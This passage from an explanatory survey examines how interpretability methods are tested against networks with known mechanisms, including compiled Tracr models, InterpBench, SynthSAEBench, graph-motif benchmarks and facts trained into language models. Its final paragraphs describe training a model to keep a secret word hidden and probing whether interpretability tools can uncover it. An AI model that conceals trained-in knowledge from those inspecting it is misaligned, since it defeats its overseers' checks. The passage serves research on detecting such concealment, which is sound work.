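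Real units labelled by human experts would include harder cases, but there is no ground truth for checking the experts' labels. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines agents that analyse attention heads and MLPs in language models, and finds that apparent agreement with human explanations can hide deeper problems with the evaluation.

Testers could add units that have no short description to the artificial collections. For example, a unit could respond to 50 words chosen at random, and the correct answer would be that the words have nothing in common. Neither FIND nor MAIA's set of artificial neurons includes such units, so always giving a confident label doesn't lower a method's score.

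## Whether results on known networks carry over to trained language models

Researchers test methods on compiled networks, planted features and artificial units because they want to use the same methods on trained language models. They might conclude that a method that fails these tests will also fail on a trained model, or that they can trust a method that passes. The builders of known networks defend the first conclusion but not the second.

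### What a failure shows

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on the most capable language models. The term is confusing, because small networks with one task each are closer to a best case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower bound. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are directions, so an SAE that fails where this is true by construction is unlikely to work on a language model.

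All three versions of the argument assume that the known network is easier than a language model in every way that matters to the method. Compiled networks often are easier; Tracr, for example, gives `is_x` its own dimension, with no interference from other variables. If a labeller can't describe `is_x` from those activations, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better when other features interfere. But a network that is simple for a person to understand can still be hard for a particular method, and InterpBench seems to contain an example.

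Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching (EAP) both did badly on InterpBench. They rely on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. ACDC, which did well, instead swaps activations and observes the result. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small. They suspect that their own training was the cause, because it continued until each network passed every swap test. A network trained this far can assign such a high probability to its answer that a slight change in an activation barely affects the output.

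Suppose, for example, that a component's activation *a* is 1 on one input and 0 on another, and that the network's confidence in its answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(a − 0.5)))

When *a* is 1, the confidence is 0.99995 and the gradient is about 0.0009. EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two activations, so it estimates that swapping them would change the confidence by about 0.0009. In fact, the swap would reduce the confidence from almost 1 to almost 0. EAP would rank the component among the least important even though it determines the answer.

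EAP-IG avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. With ten evenly spaced points, its estimate in this example is 0.998, which is nearly correct. Gupta and colleagues also used ten points and found that EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC on the same networks.

If this explanation is right, the low scores are partly due to how thoroughly the testers trained their networks, and the same methods might do better on a model with less confident outputs. Gupta and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility. They also mention that other researchers had already found problems with EAP, so the method itself may account for some of the low scores. A tester could test the explanation by running the methods on copies of each network saved earlier in training, when the gradients were larger.

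A failure on a single network is even harder to interpret. Across the 16 main models, a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time (p ≈ 0.0004). Yet on one of the models, Case 33, every method except EAP outperformed ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work. A benchmark with only Case 33 would have given the wrong impression of ACDC. The MIB benchmark has the same weakness because it includes only one known circuit.

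SynthSAEBench is also harder than some language models in one respect, because its features overlap more. The similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages 0.15, about what a small model such as Gemma-2-2b might have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that in a model with at least 6,000 dimensions, this average would be below 0.1 even for ten trillion features with random directions. An SAE that fails on the benchmark because of this overlap might therefore do better on a larger model, if that model's features point in roughly random directions.

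Lindner and colleagues acknowledge another exception to the minimum bar, for methods that depend on something real models have and compiled ones lack. Sparse autoencoders are probably an example, because they separate overlapping features and Tracr's variables don't overlap.

A low score is therefore a reason to look for the cause. It is evidence against using the method on language models if the same cause applies to them, as it does when a labeller ignores the strength of activations, but much weaker evidence if the cause is peculiar to the test.

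### What a success shows

A method can also succeed for reasons that don't apply to language models. Lindner and colleagues warn that compiled models are likely to fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers, and that a tool may rely on this. For example, each variable in a Tracr model lines up with one or more of the network's dimensions. At the last letter of the input `x a c x`, the `frac_prevs` model has a value of 1 in the dimension for `is_x` and 0.5 in the one for `frac_prevs`. If a tester rotated these two dimensions by 45 degrees and adjusted the weights to match, the model would give the same outputs, but the two values would be about 1.06 and 0.35, each a mixture of both variables. A method that labels one dimension at a time could label the original model perfectly and fail on the rotated one. Lindner and colleagues suggest such a rotation as a simple way to remove this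 advantage.

Other differences are harder to remove. Many circuits in language models raise or lower the probability of certain next tokens, whereas a RASP program has one definite output for each input. Attention in RASP either selects a position or ignores it, while an attention head in a trained model can give different weights to many positions. A high score on compiled models does not show how a method handles such components.

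Gupta and colleagues also caution that results on their small trained networks, which each implement one algorithm, may not carry over to the larger models researchers care about. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend developing SAEs on synthetic data and then checking the promising ones on language models.

### Five patterns that were already known

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make one stronger claim, that performance on their synthetic data transfers to SAEs on language models. Their reason is that the benchmark reproduces five patterns researchers had seen in those SAEs.

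| Pattern in SAEs on language models | Year of the earliest cited report | Result on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction | 2025 | Best recovery of planted features, poor reconstruction |
| Matching Pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction but poor latents | 2025 | Best reconstruction, poor recovery |
| Latents detect concepts less well than classifiers trained on the correct answers | 2025 | F1 of at most about 0.88 for SAEs and 0.974 for classifiers |
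| With more active latents, recall rises and precision falls | 2025 | The same trade-off between 15 and 45 active latents |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well | 2024 | Nearly identical F1 with 20 or 25 active latents |

The benchmark dates from 2026, when these patterns were already known. This weakens the evidence, because designers can adjust a simulation, even unintentionally, until it reproduces the results they hope for. There is no sign that this happened here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took some settings from measurements of real models. For example, the average length of their activation vectors, 28, matches a late layer of the language model Pythia-160m. The contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs also stayed broadly the same when they varied the correlations between features, how often features are active, how much their strengths vary and the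 depth of the hierarchy, so it doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings.

Some of the patterns are also weaker evidence than others. Almost any test would show the trade-off between precision and recall, because an SAE with more active latents will usually detect more occurrences of a feature and raise more false alarms. It is also unsurprising that a classifier trained on the correct answers does better than an SAE trained without them.

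The contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs is more specific, but it also has weaknesses. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to separate general concepts from specific ones, and the synthetic data contain a planted hierarchy that suits this design. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same data with different settings and another measure of recovery, Matryoshka came last. The evidence from language models comes largely from SAEBench, and Chanin later advised against using two of its tests, so its agreement with the synthetic results is weak evidence that either is correct.

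A prediction would be better evidence, and at least one of the benchmark's results could provide one. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better when features overlapped more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this on synthetic data, with no language-model result to reproduce. If the same thing happens in language models, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction advantage should be larger in models with fewer dimensions, where features should overlap more, other things being equal. Researchers could check this without knowing the true features, although models of different sizes also differ in other ways.

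### When a network ignores the planted answer

The generator in SynthSAEBench puts the planted features into the activations, so they are certain to be there. If a tester instead plants a feature in the training data, the network may not learn to use it. Researchers who study explanations of graph networks have examined this problem closely.

A graph network takes as input a set of nodes joined by connections, such as a molecule or a social network. To create a test, researchers attach a small pattern, called a motif, to some random graphs and train a network to recognise which graphs contain it. An explanation method then scores each node by its importance to the network's answer, and the tester checks whether the highest-scoring nodes are in the motif. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a study of these methods, objects to this procedure. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural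 Networks* (2022) explains that the network may rely on something other than the motif, in which case an accurate explanation would get a low score. It also describes the opposite problem, that some planted answers are so easy to find that choosing a node or connection at random can recover them.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, measured how much the choice of ground truth matters. They trained three types of graph network on four tasks, and every network classified all the graphs correctly. In one task, the networks had to distinguish graphs containing a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) from graphs containing a ring of five nodes. Both shapes have five nodes, but the house has six connections and the ring has five. In a graph of 25 nodes, the extra connection raises the average number of connections per node from 2 to 2.08. A network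 could therefore solve the task by measuring this average, without recognising either shape.

One of the three types, an echo state network, seems to have done this. The table compares it with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), using an explanation method called CAM. A value of 1 means CAM's importance scores match the answer key perfectly, and random importance scores give about 0.5. The alternative key marks the nodes with the most connections.

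| Task | Echo state, planted motif | Echo state, connections | GIN, planted motif | GIN, connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | 0.769 | 1.0 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| Grid or no grid | 0.806 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
| Grid and house, or only one of them | 0.696 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.847 |

A tester with only the planted answers would have concluded that CAM makes many mistakes on the echo state network, although it makes none when scored against the other key. The remaining task was to identify the colour of a house. The average number of connections did not help there, because its range was the same for both colours. On that task, CAM scored at least 0.99 against the planted answer for all three types of network.

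However, this evidence about the networks comes from the explanation methods. Another method, integrated gradients, matched the connections key perfectly on two tasks even for GIN, which seemed to rely on the motif in at least one of them. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that gradients favour well-connected nodes when the nodes carry no other information. A more direct test would be to add connections elsewhere in the graph, without changing the motif, and see whether the network's answer changes.

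A network can also use only part of the planted pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) finds that in an earlier test, which planted a house motif, the square or the triangle alone predicts the correct label almost as reliably as the whole house. A network that recognised only the triangle would do well, but an explanation that marked only the triangle would lose points for leaving out the square. The paper proposes searching for the smallest motif that accounts for the particular network's predictions and using that as the correct explanation. This would make the test more accurate, but the tester would have to analyse the network before using it to test a method of analysis. Lindner and colleagues had the same difficulty when compression changed the encoding in `sort_unique`.

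The objection affects some known networks more than others. A compiler sets the weights to carry out the program, so a compiled network can't learn a shortcut. Strict training penalises shortcuts, though not perfectly. In a toy model of superposition, the experimenter can see from the weights which features the network dropped. But researchers who fine-tune a language model on text with a planted fact can't tell from the text how the model stores the fact, or whether a given activation is related to it.

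### The microprocessor and the case for better tests

Neuroscientists have a similar problem because they have no complete account of a brain to check their analyses against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic microprocessor, the 6502, which engineers understand at every level, from its transistors to its overall flow of logic. The methods included disabling parts to see what stopped working and looking for parts whose activity tracked particular events. The results were plausible but did not show how the processor works.

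The experiment is good evidence that a plausible result can be wrong or unhelpful. A feature label that fits all its excerpts could also be wrong or unhelpful, because the labeller works much as a neuroscientist does when describing the events that make a cell active. The chip also shows that what counts as a correct answer depends on the level of description. Someone could describe exactly when a transistor switches on and still not know which instruction the processor is carrying out. Similarly, a label can be true of a latent without explaining what the network is doing.

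The experiment's implications for brains are less clear. People designed the chip with a separate part for each job, but evolution may have organised brains differently. A method that fails on the chip might therefore work better on a brain, just as a gradient-based method might work better on a less certain network.

Interpretability researchers disagree about how far tests on networks with known mechanisms can settle doubts about their methods. Supporters argue that an analysis can go wrong in many ways, and that testing it on a network with a known answer can reveal them all at once. In their view, the only doubt left is whether the network is realistic enough, and researchers can work on that by building more realistic ones.

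The sceptics reply that this doubt is hard to remove. With ordinary training, nobody can be sure that the network learned the expected algorithm. If the builder forces it to learn one, both the training and the algorithm may be unrealistic. The sceptics still think such tests are worthwhile, but they don't think researchers can make progress just by trying to raise the score. That approach works fairly well in image recognition, where the score measures the ability people want. In interpretability, a higher score may only mean that a method has become better suited to the test networks.

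InterpBench's results so far support the sceptics. Its networks have much more natural weights than compiled networks do, but they still implement algorithms that people chose, and some may not implement them exactly. Better networks may still be possible, and training many circuits into one model, as has been proposed, would answer part of the criticism.

Researchers can check an account of how a network adds numbers because they know exactly what addition is, but they have no comparable definition of what it means for activations to represent a car or a plan. Even a builder with complete control of a network would have to choose a definition before writing down the correct labels, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different one.

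### Known answers inside trained models

Researchers can avoid part of this dilemma by using an ordinarily trained model and testing only the parts for which they have an independent answer. The table shows four sources of such answers and how far each provides the units, the correspondence, the words and a fair sample.

| Source of the answer | Units | Correspondence | Words | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
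| Variables in a sentence pattern | Directions in chosen components | Tested by editing activations | Yes | A real language model, but one type of sentence |
| State of a board game | No | No | Yes | A trained network, but no ordinary text |
| Circuit analysed by hand | Components | Tested by swapping or replacing components | Yes | Mostly small networks or narrow tasks |
| Fact or behaviour added by training | No | No | Yes, for the model as a whole | A real language model with unusual extra training |

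Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use sentence variables. They work with GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, where the sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary". Three things vary from one sentence to the next: the correct answer, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first. For each value of each variable, they calculate a direction at chosen places in the model. For example, the direction for the answer "Mary" is

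u(answer = Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

Suppose one number in the activation vector averages 2 over all sentences, 5 when the answer is "Mary" and 1 when it is "John". Subtracting the overall average gives its entry in each direction: 3 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". To change the answer from "Mary" to "John", the researchers subtract the "Mary" direction and add the "John" direction, which lowers this number by 4.

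Makelov and colleagues then test whether the model uses these directions. In one test, they replace each activation with the overall average plus the three directions that apply to the sentence. Without this replacement, the log-probability of the correct name is on average about 3.3 higher than that of the repeated name, which makes the correct name roughly 27 times as likely. They measure how much of this difference remains after the replacement, and conclude that the three directions contain the information the task needs. In another test, they edit the answer as described above and check whether the model predicts the same next word as when they insert the activation from a real sentence with the other name.

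These tests answer much of the objection about unused features. If the model did not use a variable at the chosen place, editing its direction there would not reliably have the right effect. But the researchers still had to choose the variables, and they took them from a circuit that others had found by hand. The alternatives they tried did no better, though this doesn't prove that the model divides the task into the same variables.

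Next, they used the directions as a standard for SAEs. They compared edits that used their directions with SAE edits, each of which could remove one latent and add another. Standard SAEs did much worse than the directions. Two newer types, gated and TopK, came close when trained on sentences from the task. A standard SAE with random dictionary directions did much worse than a trained one, so the trained SAEs had learned something useful about the task.

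An edit can also succeed even if the SAE hasn't separated the three variables. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of their values, so removing one latent and adding another would replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the original activation each edit removes.

The same set-up allows a limited test of labels. For each latent, the researchers looked for the best description in terms of the three variables, such as "the answer is Mary", including combinations of values. Many latents had a description with an F1 above 0.8. For example, if the answer is "Mary" in 100 sentences, and a latent is active in 90 of them and in 20 others, the F1 is 0.86 even though the description is wrong for 30 sentences. Choosing the best of many candidate descriptions also raises the scores, and the researchers call this part of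 their work exploratory. The test shows that the latents of a trained model can match known variables fairly well, but the descriptions came from a list prepared in advance and not from a labelling model.

Board games provide many more labels with less effort. In chess, each of 12 kinds of piece can stand on 64 squares, which gives 768 labels such as "white queen on d1". Excluding the squares where pawns can never stand leaves 736. A script can follow the moves and calculate each latent's F1 score for each label.

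Makelov and colleagues mention an earlier test of this kind, by Karvonen and others, which used the contents of the board and simple strategic arrangements. They worry that such concepts make sense to people but may not match the model's computation. For example, a network might record whether a piece belongs to the player about to move instead of whether it is white. The label "white queen" would then fit only on every other move, and a low score would reflect the wrong labels as much as a bad SAE. They have the same concern about tests based on facts, such as properties of named people and places.

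Circuits analysed by hand can show in more detail how a trained network works. Lindner and colleagues describe a study by Neel Nanda and others of a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2. The researchers replaced parts of the network with idealised versions of what they thought those parts computed, and found that this could improve its performance. If they had misunderstood the parts, the replacement would probably have made the network worse. Their account could therefore serve as an answer key for that network, with far better support than most answer keys have.

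Few analyses are that secure. Researchers had described "induction heads", attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. Lindner and colleagues note that a later study had to modify this account even for small transformers with only attention layers. Anyone testing methods against the original account would have marked them wrong for correctly finding what it had missed.

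Finally, researchers can train a chosen fact or behaviour into a language model and test whether a tool that explains activations in text reveals it. For example, they might train a model to keep the word "lighthouse" secret, then give the tool activations from a conversation in which the model refuses to say the word. The researchers know the correct answer in words, and most of the model comes from ordinary training. But they don't know from the training data which latent or direction stores the secret, so they can't use the test to check whether a label for any one unit is correct.

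The result also depends on which activations the tester chooses, because the model may not represent the secret at every position in the conversation. If the tool finds nothing at a position where the secret is absent, it is right, but a tester going by the key would count that as a failure. A correct answer can also be misleading, because a tool that is itself a language model may guess the secret from clues in the conversation. To check for this, the tester can run the same conversation through a copy of the model without the extra training and give the tool those activations. If the tool still answers "lighthouse", the answer didn't come from the planted secret.
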